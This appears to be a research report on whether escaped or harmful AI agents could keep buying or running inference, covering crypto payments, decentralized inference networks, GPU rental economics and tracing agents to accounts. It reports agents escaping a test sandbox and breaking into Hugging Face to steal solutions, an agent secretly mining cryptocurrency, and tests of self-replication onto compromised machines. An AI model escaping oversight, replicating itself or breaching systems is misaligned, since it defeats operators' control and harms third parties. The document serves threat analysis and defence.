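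In both cases, the issuer knew which addresses to block. A scam victim would usually know the address that received their money, but the scammer can pay for inference from a different one. A host that had identified the agent could supply the paying address, but it could also refuse to serve the agent. A freeze would be more useful when the agent keeps moving between hosts and pays all of them from one wallet.

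Freezing an agent's wallet also costs its operator little. An agent that spends $11.50 a day needs only a few dollars in its wallet at a time, and the operator can create a new wallet for free. According to Chainalysis, the median new wallet on x402 now makes its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit. But a freeze would permanently stop an abandoned agent with only one wallet, and an agent that has escaped its operator would have to move its money before the freeze or find more.

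Swapping USDC for a currency that no company can freeze wouldn't help the agent much, because most sellers want USDC. Hodge found that it made up 99.6% of the value of x402 payments. The agent would have to swap back into USDC at a new address before buying anything, and unless it hid the swap well, an investigator could trace the money to that address.

### Checks at exchanges and facilitators

US and EU law requires cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. An operator who buys USDC at Coinbase and sends it to an agent's wallet leaves a public record of the transfer, and Coinbase knows who made it. Operators also tend to add funds repeatedly. About 90% of the active wallets in Chainalysis's sample received another deposit within 30 days, and each deposit gives investigators another chance to find the source.

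The public ledger makes part of this search easier than it would be with card payments. The top 112 wallets made half the payments that Ling and colleagues studied. When they grouped wallets by who funded them, the top three groups made half. They did this without a court order or any company's private records. But they could not trace money back through an exchange, so police would still need the exchange to identify the customer who sent it. The trail might also lead to a stolen account, or to other agents if this agent earned its money by selling services.

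Facilitators could also check who is paying, but x402 doesn't require it. Coinbase's *x402 Facilitator* describes two functions, verifying a payment and settling it, and verification under the protocol concerns whether the payment is valid, not who the payer is. US sanctions law still applies to American companies such as Coinbase and Circle, which runs two facilitators of its own. The Treasury's sanctions list includes some cryptocurrency addresses, and a facilitator can automatically compare every payer's address with them. This would catch a North Korean hacking group that reused a listed wallet, but not a romance scammer or the same group using a new wallet.

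The usual warning signs for money laundering don't work well for agents' payments. Hodge observes that these payments fall below almost any limit on value but exceed almost any limit on number. A bank would find it odd if a customer made 500 payments in an afternoon, but that is normal for an agent.

### Proposals to identify agents as payers

An x402 payment doesn't show whether the payer is an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that such a payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other signed USDC transfer. Several proposals would add this information.

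One is a public registry. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum family of blockchains, lets an agent's owner register the agent and the address it pays from. Registration is voluntary, nobody verifies ownership claims, and Hodge reports that most participants don't use it. A scammer would have no reason to register, and could use a false name if they did.

The card networks have proposed stricter protocols. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests with a key that Visa has on file, so sellers can tell approved agents from unknown programs. AP2's mandates go further by linking each purchase to a user's consent. If hosts accepted only agents with such credentials, they would regain a check comparable to requiring a card. A signed mandate could also help a host find the person responsible for an agent that goes wrong.

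But hosts would have to turn away everyone else, and they have the same commercial reasons to avoid this as to avoid passport checks. The law also doesn't settle who would be responsible. Visa says that if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending, responsibility could fall on the person who assigned the task, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the seller, and it finds no clear precedent for choosing among them.

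### The case for open payment, and the lost identity check

Supporters of machine payments first point to the cost of card payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would make the fee on a 2.3-cent round thirteen times the price. Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, told Grigera Naón that stablecoins offer both the speed and the low cost that commerce between AIs would need.

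This argument is stronger for buying from hundreds of unfamiliar sellers than for buying inference. A customer who adds $5 to an account by card pays one fee of about 45 cents and gets 217 rounds, so the fee is about a fifth of a cent per round. Prepaid credits have for years made small payments practical for anyone willing to open an account.

Open payment has several advantages over prepaid credits. The student without a bank card could buy inference, as could someone in a country whose banks the card networks don't serve. A host that issues no API keys can't leak them. Each x402 signature authorises one transfer of a fixed amount to one address, so a thief who copied it would gain nothing. A thief who stole the wallet's secret key, however, could empty the wallet. A wallet also limits what a faulty agent can spend. If the shop's price-watching agent got stuck fetching the same page, it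 would stop when its wallet ran out, while an account with automatic top-ups would keep charging the card.

The opposing concern is that a host that sells to any wallet can no longer ban anyone, because an operator whose address is refused can return from a new one within minutes at no cost. Hodge notes that x402 was not designed to establish who is responsible for a payment, and that because no person approves the payment, a reviewer has no chance to hold it. This could decide whether an agent that has escaped its operator can get inference, since it would need only a few dollars in USDC and would not have to steal a key or lie on a sign-up page.

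How much worse this makes things depends on how well the card check worked. The check never stopped thieves with stolen cards, and OpenRouter's customers can already avoid it. It does work against careless operators and ordinary repeat offenders, who are probably much more common than escaped agents. A host could keep some of that protection by selling only small amounts to unknown wallets until they provide a card, a mandate or a name. A limit of $1 a day would cover 43 rounds, enough for the student but not for a day's work by the $11.50 agent. The agent's operator could get around the limit by splitting the work among a dozen wallets, but if they all drew on the same source of funds, the host could link them on the public ledger.

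## Networks that serve models without a central operator

Wallet payments can hide a customer's identity from a host. Some networks try to replace the host by paying many independent machine owners to run models. If such a network has no central operator, nobody can close an agent's account there.

In the more common design, each machine or cluster runs a whole model, and the network assigns requests to operators and sets their pay. Chutes, AkashML and io.net work this way. In the other design, each machine stores only some of the model's layers, and every request passes through a chain of machines. Petals, a research project released in 2022, is the best-known example.

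### A request to Chutes

Chutes runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays newly created coins, called TAO, to groups of machines that provide a service. Each group is a "subnet", and the machine owners are "miners". Chutes' *Security/Integrity* and Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026) describe the path of a request:

1. The operator opens an account, creates an API key and pays by card through Stripe or with cryptocurrency such as TAO.
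2. The agent's program sends its prompt to llm.chutes.ai, an address run by Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware company.
3. The company's validator, a central server that also checks the miners, relays the encrypted request to one of them.
4. The miner's machine runs the model inside a software package that Chutes built and signed. The model server accepts only calls that carry the validator's signature.
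5. The reply returns to the agent through the validator.

The blockchain handles payments to miners, but prompts do not pass through it. The miners are anonymous, and anyone with suitable hardware can become one, but they can serve Chutes customers only through the validator. If Chutes revokes a key, the agent using it loses access to all the miners at once.

Some requests may not reach a miner. Under the terms of 1 November, an outside inference company, possibly in Asia, may serve any model that Chutes does not run on encrypted hardware, so Chutes can be an ordinary reseller of these models. The outside company can require Chutes to suspend a customer's access to them immediately and without notice.

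Murty's *AkashML* describes a similar arrangement on Akash, a marketplace where data centres offer graphics processors. Customers open an account, get a key and send every request to one address, and AkashML passes each one to one of more than 65 data centres. API Evangelist's *io.net* also lists a single inference API for io.net's customers, although that network draws on idle consumer and data-centre processors.

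### A request to a split model

The BigScience research collaboration developed Petals so that people without data-centre hardware could use BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM's weights took up about 350 gigabytes and a good gaming card held 24, so volunteers each loaded a few of the model's 70 layers.

The user's program looked up which machines held which layers in a directory spread across the volunteers' machines. It picked a chain of machines that together held all 70 layers, turned the prompt into lists of numbers, and sent them to the first machine. Each machine applied its layers and passed the result to the next. The user's program turned the final result into one token, then repeated the process for the next one. If a volunteer disconnected, the program found another with the same layers and sent it the earlier inputs.

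These trips made Petals slow. With four machines in the chain, each token needs five trips across the network, including the one back to the user. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, the delay alone limits the model to four tokens a second. BLOOM ran at about one token a second, and the developers later reported up to six for a smaller Llama model. At six tokens a second, the output for the 500 rounds of the $11.50 task priced earlier would take 23 hours to write, plus the time to read the prompts. A host running at 60 tokens a second would write the same output in a little over two hours.

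Petals had no customer accounts, payments or company API. A volunteer could ignore a particular user's address, but the user's program would switch to another volunteer. Blocking a user was easiest at the layers held by the fewest volunteers. If only two volunteers held layers 40 to 45, for example, they could block anyone by both refusing. The developers warned that volunteers might be able to recover the text from the numbers they received, so volunteers could also have noticed some abuse.

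Ambient, a newer network, took part of its design from Petals. Ambient's *Network architecture* describes splitting a model of more than 600 billion parameters across unreliable machines, but for now Ambient mostly resembles the whole-model networks. According to Ambient's *Run a node*, serving its main model requires data-centre hardware, and new miners join in groups under an agreement with the Ambient team. A version for consumer machines is still planned.

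### Who controls the parts

| Part | Chutes | AkashML | Ambient | Petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, domain and API | Chutes Global Corp. | The Akash team | The Ambient team | No API; new users contact a few known machines first |
| Software | Chutes builds and signs it | The Akash team manages the service | Ambient supplies the miners' software | The developers, but volunteers choose when to update |
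| Checks on machines | Chutes' validator | The Akash team, presumably | Other miners, chosen at random by past work | Each user's program |
| Machines | Anonymous miners, or an outside inference company | Independent data centres | Miners approved by Ambient | Volunteers |
| Coin that pays for machines | TAO and a subnet coin | Akash's own coin | Ambient's own coin, on a test network | None |

Chutes also depends on other companies. Agar explains in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that the Chutes validator uses AlloyDB, a Google Cloud database. Google could therefore interrupt the service, though perhaps not for long, since Chutes moved its whole validator elsewhere when an earlier provider tried to raise prices sharply. However, Chutes chose when to make that move, and a sudden suspension would leave it less time.

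Exchanges that list TAO influence the network more slowly. If the largest ones delisted it, miners would find it harder to sell their rewards and some would probably leave, but the API would still work that day.

Supporters describe these networks as more open than their terms of service make them. TAO Daily's *Bittensor's Biggest Subnet Speaks Out* contrasts Chutes with centralised platforms that can "restrict access based on policy or geography". Chutes' own terms bar people in Iran, Cuba and North Korea, among other places. To enforce this, the company screens accounts and payments and may use network addresses. It can also suspend anyone whose use puts another person at risk, which would cover a romance scam.

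AkashChat can suspend suspicious accounts, according to its *Terms of Service*, but it also lets people use it anonymously, with limits tied to their network address. At launch, AkashML gave each new account $100 in credits, enough for about 33,000 rounds of the earlier agent's work at the launch prices for Llama 3.3 70B. A banned operator would therefore have had a good reason to sign up again.

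The clearest refusals so far have affected whole groups of users. Chutes used to give some users 200 free requests a day. It withdrew these in two steps, in February and March (*Community Announcement*, 2026), which TAO Daily describes as partly a way to reduce abuse.

In July 2024, a thief used a tampered software package to steal about $8 million in TAO. The Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor and at the time ran the machines that confirmed its transactions, responded by halting the entire chain. A similar halt would cut off miners' rewards but wouldn't necessarily interrupt service for Chutes' customers, because their prompts travel outside the chain.

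Ambient's miners have less power to refuse a customer than the Ambient team does. Ambient's web service accepts a request and auctions it, and miners bid to answer it within a set time. A miner who objects to a customer can decline to bid, assuming it can tell who the customer is, but another will take the request. If the winner fails to deliver, it loses its deposit and, according to Ambient's *Testnet*, the network auctions the request again. The auction works much like a router's fallback to another provider. The Ambient team could still turn the customer away at the web service, before any auction.

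### How a network checks a stranger's machine

A miner earns more by running a small, cheap model and passing off its output as a large model's. The customer may not notice, because the reply is still fluent.

Ambient compares logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before it picks one. A different model produces different scores. In Ambient's *Proof of Logits*, the miner hashes the scores for each token into a short code as it generates the text. A validator then picks a random token, runs the same model on the text up to that point and compares codes. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so Ambient first converts the scores to a form that should come out the same on all of them.

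Checking one random token will catch a miner that used the wrong model for the whole reply, because any token would reveal the substitution. The check is much less likely to catch a small change. A miner that altered ten tokens in a 4,000-token reply would pass 99.75% of the time, and ten tokens could be enough to change where an agent sends a payment.

Ambient puts the cost of checking below 0.1%, since the validator generates one token where the miner generated thousands. This seems too low for agents, because a model has to process all the text before a token to produce that token's scores. In the earlier example, a round with 20,000 prompt tokens costs 2.3 cents, including 2 cents for reading the prompt. Unless the validator already has that text in its cache, one check would cost almost as much as the round. Checking one round in a hundred would keep the extra cost below 1%.

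The checks run after the reply is sent, so they do not slow the agent down, but the agent may act on a false reply before a validator rejects it. Ambient's *Verifiable AI inference, on an open network* (2026) advertises every call as "independently verifiable", but according to Ambient's technical documentation, the API does not yet return the verification data to customers.

Random checks work only if cheating costs more than it earns. If a false reply saves a miner one cent and the network checks one reply in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $1. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol that uses this calculation to make running each machine honestly the most profitable choice. This may not deter a miner who wants to sabotage a particular agent rather than make money.

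Validators also have a reason to cheat, because approving everything saves them work. *VeriLLM* (2025) has the same machines run inference and validate it, without being able to tell which job they are doing, and uses rewards meant to make approving without checking unprofitable. It estimates that validation takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference, and it needs only one honest validator.

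Ambient's and VeriLLM's checks both require someone else to run part of the customer's request. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) avoids this by adding test tokens to a disguised prompt. The customer already knows the right scores for these tokens, and the machine can't tell them from the real ones. The check takes little computation, but it depends on a method of running a model on text the machine cannot read, and such methods are usually slow. Mathematical proofs that need no trust in any validator are slower still. Ambient estimates that they take roughly 1,000 times as much computation as the inference.

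Chutes relies on its own validator instead. The validator times a series of calculations to confirm that a miner has the graphics processor it claims to have. It also requests the hash of a random slice of the model's files, and ties a code for each output token to the exact version of the model. Chutes immediately removes any miner that fails a check or doesn't answer. Some of the checking software is secret, so outsiders have to trust Chutes's claim that it works.

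Encrypted hardware, which Phala also uses, provides stronger evidence of what a machine is running. Moving to this hardware forced Chutes to cut many of the models it offered. On 1 May, OpenRouter listed 11 models from Chutes and 73 from DeepInfra.

Proof that a machine runs the expected software offers little protection if that software has a security flaw. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's encrypted machines between 6 and 8 November, through a control function that NEAR AI had not protected with a password. Chutes uses the same model server, SGLang, but says it sets a password and blocks direct connections from outside.

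### How much traffic the networks carry

OpenRouter and Vantage recorded these daily token counts on OpenRouter:

| Seller | 1 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AkashML | 2.2 billion | 26.1 billion |
| Chutes | 20.0 billion | 9.6 billion |
| Ambient | 0.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| io.net | 1.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| The four networks together | 23.9 billion | 45.1 billion |
| DeepInfra | 111.9 billion | 527.7 billion |

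The networks' traffic nearly doubled, but OpenRouter grew much faster, so their share fell from about 1% to 0.25%. On 27 November, none of them was among Vantage's fifteen largest hosts, the smallest of which served about 610 billion tokens.

Chutes also sells directly. TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* estimates that it handles 160 billion tokens a day and has more than 400,000 users. Its revenue suggests a lower token count. TAO Daily reports that Chutes' best days brought in just over $20,000, and Agar (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*, gives average revenue of $282,000 per trillion tokens over the 90 days to July. If both figures describe roughly the same period, a $20,000 day means about 71 billion tokens. The higher estimate may date from before Chutes ended free use.

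Ambient reported an average of 7.6 billion tokens a day for one week in June. OpenRouter alone recorded a similar daily volume for Ambient in August, so Ambient probably had few direct customers.

The networks aren't obviously cheaper than ordinary hosts. Murty advertises savings of 70–85% with AkashML, but compares its price per token with the cost of reserving whole machines on Amazon's cloud. Vantage's estimates for 26 August come to about 44 cents per million tokens at AkashML and $1.00 at Chutes, compared with 16 cents at DeepInfra, an ordinary host. The sellers offer different models, which could explain much of the difference.

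### Whether anyone can shut them off

The argument that these networks cannot be shut off is strongest when applied to the miners' machines. If a government seized one Chutes miner's hardware, the service would barely be affected, and the government would have trouble finding the other machines. Much of the software is public, so if the company behind Chutes closed, its miners could eventually regroup under a new company.

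An agent would notice the closure much sooner, because it reaches all those miners through one company's address. For now, Chutes, AkashML and io.net give an agent three more hosts to choose from, each with an operator that can close an account. They make it harder to get every host to refuse, but no harder than three ordinary hosts would.

They also depend on the router for customers. In November, OpenRouter disconnected three hosts after a security researcher found that someone had misused secrets planted in prompts. Miller says one was apparently Phala, which had been getting most of its traffic from OpenRouter. Phala's OpenRouter traffic fell from between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day to zero after 11 November. Its machines could still run models but received hardly any requests.

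Chutes plans to depend less on its own company. *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) describes a federation of sellers in countries such as the United States, Britain and Singapore that would share the same machines. If one country restricted a model, the seller there would stop offering it and hand its share of the machines to a seller elsewhere. This would protect access to models better than it would protect individual customers, because each seller could still ban a scammer. Chutes would also still control all the machines unless other companies could approve software for them and run their own validators.

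Funding is another weakness of these networks. According to TAO Daily, customers' payments cover about two-thirds of Chutes' costs, and newly created coins cover the rest. If the coins became worthless, Chutes would have to raise its revenue by half or cut its costs by a third to break even. Petals relies on unpaid volunteers, who have little reason to keep expensive machines running for strangers.

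The four networks' August traffic on OpenRouter would support about 4,300 agents that each complete one $11.50 task a day. A million such agents would need 230 times as much traffic. The machines would also have to be large enough to run the best open-weight models, so they would probably be in data centres, whose owners can evict tenants. Splitting the models across home computers would avoid data centres, but someone would first have to find a way to make far fewer network trips per token.

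Even if a network had enough machines, a single company could easily refuse to serve agents if they had to go through its API. Agents would need several independent access points, or a way to find and pay miners directly from a wallet. They would also need a way to check for themselves whether an unknown miner had used the right model. Ambient has built parts of this, including an auction that can replace a failed miner and spot checks that take little computation. But its chain is still a test network, and its paying customers reach it through a website that the Ambient team controls.

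## Renting GPUs instead of buying inference

An operator refused by every host could still run an open-weight model on rented graphics processors (GPUs). Anyone can download the model's weights, and the software to serve it is also free. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, supported Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day the model was released. A machine with enough memory and the money to rent it are harder to find, and how much memory and money the operator needs depends mainly on the model's size.

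### Memory for a large model and a small one

The memory needed for a model's weights is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. The weights must all fit in the GPUs' memory at once. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but it needs all of them loaded because the next token may use a different set. The machine also needs working memory, mostly for the text of the conversations in progress.

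Kimi K3 should take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) per parameter. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, puts the actual size at 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. K3.1 Pro is the same size. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which would be enough for 1.4 terabytes but is about 25 gigabytes short of the actual size. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 743 for working memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3* also calls for at least eight top-end processors from Nvidia or AMD.

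Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is much smaller, with 35 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, the parameters take up 35 gigabytes and fit easily on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020 with up to 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing them at half a byte each reduces the total to 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes.

### Hourly rent

On 12 November, Spheron rented out eight B300s for $53.92 an hour. This was a "spot" price, so the company could take the machine back without notice. Each GPU holds a different part of Kimi K3, so losing any of them stops the whole model. Spot prices also move quickly. On Spheron, the price of one type of GPU doubled in an afternoon, while ordinary rentals of several types sold out.

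*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) puts the rent of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. Thunder Compute, a small GPU cloud, advertises suitable machines from $1.09 an hour. Gaming cards are cheaper on peer-to-peer marketplaces, where individuals and small data centres rent out their machines. On Vast.ai, one of the best-known of these marketplaces, a 24-gigabyte card typically cost 30 to 40 cents an hour in 2025.

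| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 35 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 1,561 GB | 35 GB at one byte per parameter |
| GPUs | Eight B300s | One A100 |
| Rent per hour | $53.92 | $1 to $2 |
| Rent for 30 days | $38,800 | $720 to $1,440 |

An operator who can't find B300s could run Kimi K3 on 32 older H100s for $70.40 an hour, but very slowly. Spheron cites one such cluster that generated 5.8 tokens a second for a single user. At that speed, the 500-round task from earlier sections would take about 24 hours and cost almost $1,700. A compressed version of the model is cheaper to run. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model at 2.5 bits per parameter, so it can run on eight H200s, which rent for about $27 an hour at Spheron's prices. However, such heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate.

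### When renting costs less than buying tokens

Renting a machine breaks even when the tokens it processes in an hour would cost as much as the hourly rent if bought from a provider. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists $3 per million prompt tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agent in the earlier examples uses 20,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens per round, so a round on Kimi K3 costs 7.5 cents, or $3.57 per million tokens overall. At that price, a machine that rents for $53.92 an hour breaks even at about 15 million tokens an hour.

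That calculation leaves out the discount for cached text, which makes up most of an agent's prompts. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached tokens. If 95% of the prompt is cached, the round costs 2.4 cents, the average price falls to $1.13 per million tokens, and the break-even point rises to 48 million tokens an hour.

Eight B300s can process more than that. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 tokens a second per GPU on agents' coding work, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight GPUs would process 175 million tokens an hour, so renting would be cheaper for an operator who used more than 27% of that capacity. About 13 agents working without pause would use that much.

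A single agent falls far short of this. If the machine generated 100 tokens a second for it, the 500-round task would take 1.4 hours, plus perhaps 50 minutes to download and load the weights first. Renting the machine would cost about $120, whereas Moonshot would charge about $12 with caching.

For the small model, however, renting a GPU and buying tokens can cost similar amounts. According to Vantage, DeepInfra's customers pay about 17 cents per million tokens for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is similar in size to the small model. At that price, an A100 rented for $1.50 an hour breaks even at about 9 million tokens an hour, and one agent working steadily could use most of that. The 500-round task would cost about $1.80 in tokens, or $2.10 in rent at the same speed of 100 tokens a second.

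imec, a Belgian research institute, compared real bills in July. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* gave the same 64 programming tasks to several models, through their developers' APIs and on GPUs priced at advertised rents. The rents assume that the machine is fully occupied for the duration of the test.

| Model | Rented machine | API cost, 64 tasks | Rent, 64 tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
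| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One H200 | $57.67 | $1.62 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Four H200s | $2.13 | $7.19 | 41.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight B200s | $92 | $71.23 | 63.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None (closed model) | $98 | None | 62.5% |

The Qwen API had no cache discount and cost 35 times as much as renting GPUs. DeepSeek's API had one and cost less than a third as much as renting, even though DeepSeek's model is larger.

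Cache discounts have since become even more important. DeepInfra lists prompt tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 at 14.7 cents per million, but 96% of them come from the cache, so customers pay an average of 0.8 cents, or 1.1 cents per million tokens including output. The four H200s that imec used for the model's predecessor rent for about $14 an hour. If the new model runs on the same hardware, renting breaks even at 1.3 billion tokens an hour, compared with 92 million at list prices. imec's machine generated at most 1,717 tokens a second, which corresponds to about 440 million prompt and output tokens an hour at DeepInfra's ratio of prompts to output. Renting the GPUs would therefore cost about three times as much as buying inference from DeepInfra, even with the machine fully loaded.

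These prices help explain why so few operators run large models themselves. An operator banned by every host could still do so if it can afford to rent the GPUs, even if buying inference would have been cheaper.

### What GPU sellers check and what they can withdraw

An operator who rents GPUs still depends on a seller who can refuse them. The seller sees less than an inference host does, normally only the account, the payments, the network traffic and how hard the GPUs are working. Air and colleagues point out that large downloads and new model servers are signs of a model copying itself, but both are routine among customers who rent GPUs. The seller would usually learn of a romance scam only through an outside complaint.

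The largest clouds check customers most carefully. At Amazon, a new account usually starts with a limit of zero on the most powerful GPU machines, and the customer has to request an increase. Staff can then ask what the machines are for. A scammer with a plausible company could pass this review, but it would take longer than making a $5 purchase at OpenRouter.

Specialist GPU clouds generally want quick sales to small customers. Thunder Compute bills by the minute, and many of its competitors let anyone with an account and a payment card start a machine right away. Some are also trying to sell directly to AI agents. In March, io.net, one of the networks described in the previous section, launched a service that lets agents rent GPU clusters "without human intervention", according to a press release in The Green Sheet, *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power*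 (2026). io.net presents the lack of lengthy onboarding as a benefit to small teams, which it is for most of them.

In 2025, the GPU marketplace Vast.ai accepted cryptocurrency and let customers start with a few dollars. On marketplaces like this, both the marketplace and the machine's owner can refuse a customer. The marketplace can close an account, which cuts the customer off from every machine it lists, while an owner can only unplug their own machine. Because owners physically control their hardware, they could read the prompts on it unless it has the encrypted chips described earlier. Few individuals own eight B300s, so an operator who wanted to run Kimi K3 would mostly be choosing among data centres, even on a marketplace.

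A refusal by a GPU seller also interrupts an agent for longer than a refusal by a host, because the operator has to find a new machine and load the 1.56-terabyte model onto it, which takes most of an hour. With a small model, the delay might be ten minutes.

Governments could require GPU sellers to do more. The American customer checks proposed in 2024 would have covered these rentals, but they never took effect. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technology for restricting what AI models do. They saw no technical obstacle to monitoring or restricting computing at data centres, but gave controls on consumer hardware the lowest grade, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

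### Whether an agent could set up its own model

In everything described so far, a person rents the machine. An agent working without a person would itself have to find the money, obtain a machine and get the model running. Researchers have tested parts of this since at least 2023.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests of four abilities: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it there. The tests include simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud company. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

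AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed 11 of those groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and two models passed 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining computing power and money than at installing copies and keeping them running. Some of the tasks imitate identity checks, so such checks alone may not stop a capable agent. AISI warned that success in simplified tests does not guarantee success in the real world, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

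RepliBench scored each ability separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested a complete sequence. They gave an agent a machine with a model on it and told the agent to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of the model there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model that ran the agent | Working copies, excluding refusals | Share |
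|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An agent that loses access to a closed model could install an open-weight model too, but its program would run on a weaker model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in only 7% of its 124 runs, partly because it refused 77 of them.

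In a separate test, Air and colleagues rented four machines on three continents and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. The model produced a chain of three working copies, each set up by the one before it, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human help.

The machines were much easier targets than real ones because they had no defences beyond the login, each had one known type of flaw, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

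An agent that rented a machine would not have to break in, so the later steps are more relevant. Once Qwen3.6-27B had full control of the second machine, it got a copy running in 16 of 28 cases (57%). Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 (83%). Most of Qwen3.6-27B's failures at this stage came when it tried to start the model after copying the weights. An agent that could keep trying would probably succeed more often, as would the strongest models released since May.

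The models in this test were following instructions, and AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations up to late 2025. But agents have occasionally sought money without being told to. According to the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, researchers affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent trying to mine cryptocurrency during its training.

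### Which agents could keep running

If every host refused an abandoned agent, it would almost certainly stop. Its program is set up to request tokens from a host or router, and nobody is there to rent a machine and change its settings. A capable agent might try to do this itself, but one whose job is to check competitors' prices has no reason to, and its owner's payment card is stored with the host or router that refused it.

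A romance scammer cut off by hosts would lose much less, a few hours and perhaps some of the quality of the messages. Affectionate messages don't require the best model. imec found that one H200 running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comfortably served 32 programming sessions at once. The same machine could probably keep up with hundreds of victims, who reply far less often than a programming tool. Renting it would cost about $83 a day at the rate imec used. The scammer would need some technical skill or help from someone who has it.

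Running agents on harder work would mean either paying a high rent or accepting a weaker model. In imec's test, moving from GLM-5.2 to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the failure rate from 37% to 63%, and errors like that would add up over a long break-in. An intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford nearly $1,300 a day for eight B300s, and it would lose no capability because it would be running the same Kimi K3 weights as the hosts. It would also have a strong model. AISI found in July that the leading open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

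An agent that has escaped its operator could rent eight B300s for an hour with $54, which is enough time to load Kimi K3 and work for a few minutes. It would have to earn about $1,300 a day to keep that machine. An A100 running a small model would cost about $36 a day, but with the smaller model the agent might not be able to earn that much or set up a new machine when it lost this one. The GPU seller could also close the agent's account as soon as somebody linked the account to the agent.

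A seller cannot take back a computer that the operator already owns. imec found that a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from Nvidia, could run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for one or two users, who would wait almost three times as long as with Claude. That would be enough for one agent that can tolerate the delay. The models that fit on such machines are also improving quickly. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B produced no working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 4 of 31.

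## Tracing a harmful agent to its account

Before a host, router or GPU seller can cut off a harmful agent, someone has to link the activity the victim sees to the account that pays for the agent.

Chocron and colleagues explain why the obvious ways of connecting an agent to its account fail. A network address often leads only to the company that rents out the server. An agent's profile on a dating site has no link to its account with a host. Software that analyzes a visitor's timing and vocabulary may show that the visitor is a bot, but not who runs it. A court can make a host disclose an account, but investigators first have to know which host to ask and roughly which conversation to ask about, because the host can't search its records knowing only that "some agent" harmed someone.

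### How OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that fetched software packages for them. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke in to steal them.

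Hugging Face saw thousands of the attacking agents' actions but little about who was behind them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's forensic timeline for 9 to 13 July. The agents worked from a hijacked sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and sent commands to Hugging Face's machines through a public dataset on its site. Anyone who traced the traffic would have reached Modal's customer, not OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

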